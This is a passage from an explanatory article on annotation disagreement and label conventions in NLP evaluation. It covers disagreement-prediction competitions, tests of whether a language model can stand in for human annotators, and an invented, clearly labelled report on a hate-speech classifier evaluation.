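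The third option is to have systems predict disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tasks. In the first, systems predict the share of annotators who choose each label. If three of five people call a reply ironic, the correct prediction is 0.6 for ironic and 0.4 for not ironic, and a system that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 is off by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. In the second, systems predict which label a particular annotator chose.

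Fifteen teams submitted predictions for datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. For irony, where 506 people had labelled texts in nine languages, the best system mispredicted 28.9% of individual labels, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. On the inference data, which had four annotators, the best error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the same baseline. Those annotators had explained their choices, and the leading systems used the explanations.

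The three best systems overall first predicted each annotator's labels and then combined them into shares. This suggests that systems can learn people's labelling habits, at least with enough information about each person. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, a limitation the organisers acknowledge. The competition therefore can't show whether such systems would work for a new team of annotators, as a cross-dataset test requires.

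The choice depends on who needs the labels. A forecast that 60% of people would object to a post may be what a social scientist wants, but a moderator would still have to decide whether to remove the post. A common scheme makes most sense where the concept is settled and only the notation differs. Dataset creators who keep each annotator's original labels leave all three options open, while a dataset that contains only harmonised labels allows only the common scheme.

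### Should a model learn from local labels?

Cohen and colleagues object to fine-tuning a model on a hospital's own labels. Part of their evidence is that a network trained on all the X-ray collections did better because its training data included images from the target collection. But the network could also have gained this advantage by learning how that hospital's X-rays look, which would be a real improvement.

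Even in content moderation, where the operator's policy defines the right answer, local labels may reflect habits that the operator doesn't want, such as stricter treatment of one dialect. A hospital may reasonably want a tool to follow the hospital's threshold for mentioning a minor finding, but not to repeat its radiologists' mistakes.

One can test whether fine-tuning has made a model better at reading the images or moved it towards local labelling practice by scoring it, before and after, against two sets of labels: the hospital's own, and those of an independent panel that applies an agreed definition. Suppose AUC on the hospital's labels rises from 0.70 to 0.80. If AUC on the panel's labels also rises, the model has probably become better at reading the images. If AUC on the panel's labels falls from 0.78 to 0.74, the model has moved towards local practice at the expense of the agreed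 definition. The panel is expensive, but it is needed because AUC on the hospital's labels rises in both cases.

### When a language model replaces the annotators

Cheap labels from a language model would make most of these recommendations easier to follow, provided the model labels as people would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of this that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

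1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators.
2. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
3. The model beats that annotator if ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
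4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. Success also varied within datasets. On skin lesion images, models passed for colour features but struggled with shape.

A model can pass while following a different convention. Suppose that, on the earlier 1,000 posts, a model applies the source rule perfectly and three target annotators each mislabel 10% of posts at random. The annotator set aside agrees better with the other two than the model does on 10.3% of posts, nearly all of them disputed. The model agrees better than the annotator does on 7.1%, nearly all of them agreed posts that the annotator mislabeled. The 3.2-point gap is well below even the 10-point allowance for crowdworkers, so with 500 posts the model would probably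 pass, although it gets all 140 disputed posts wrong. It would fail badly on the disputed posts alone, which is a good reason to run the test on them separately.

Skewed labels can also make scores misleading. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a dataset of summaries whose annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral ranked first on this dataset by the measure used to compare models, largely because it also gave top scores very often, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores.

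The original test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by replacing one human label per item with the model's and checking how much agreement falls. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. In simulations with two groups of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model separately against each group whose perspective matters. For a cross-dataset evaluation, that means one test against source annotators and another against target annotators. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when agreement is very low.

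### A completed report

The report below describes an invented evaluation. Its entries on annotators and guidelines overlap with the fields in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), which record whether the annotators were people or models and whether they had instructions, rubrics and examples. If a language model had done any of the labelling, the report should also give the model's version, prompt and settings, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend.

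| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether a news site can use a hate speech classifier trained on forum posts |
| Source label | "Hateful (Forum)": any slur counts; stereotypes without an insult do not |
| Target label | "Hateful (News)": quoted slurs do not count; stereotypes do |
| Published material | Both guidelines with examples, the code that prepares the labels, and individual labels under random ID numbers |
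| Annotators | Three trained moderators for each guideline, who saw neither the classifier's output nor each other's labels; no language models |
| Sample | 410 random comments from the news site; the scores leave out 10 that were ambiguous under at least one guideline |
| Hateful comments among the other 400 | 72 under the source rule, 60 under the target rule, 48 under both |
| Kappa | 0.70 among source annotators, 0.74 among target annotators, 0.48 between the groups (0.67 when normalised) |
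| Ceiling | 364 agreed comments, so accuracy 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.93); F1 0.73 |
| Score by the target convention | Accuracy 0.87 (0.84 to 0.90); F1 0.62 |
| Score by the source convention | Accuracy 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96); F1 0.83 |
| Agreed comments | 344 of 364 correct; F1 0.80 |
| Disputed comments | Source label on 31, target label on 5 |
| Causes of the 51 errors by the target convention | 31 convention mismatches (61%, interval 47% to 73%) and 20 model failures |
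| Errors on the 50 comments with a slur | 21 false alarms, as predicted, and 1 miss |
| Errors on the other 350 comments | 12 false alarms and 17 misses |
| Reference model trained on news comments | Accuracy 0.93; correct on 45 of the 50 comments with a slur |
| Classifier after training on 60 further news comments | Accuracy 0.92 with target labels and 0.88 with source labels for the same comments |
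| Conclusion | The difference in rules probably caused most of the errors. The original classifier is still unsuitable for this site, because 33 of the 75 comments it flagged were harmless under the site's rules |
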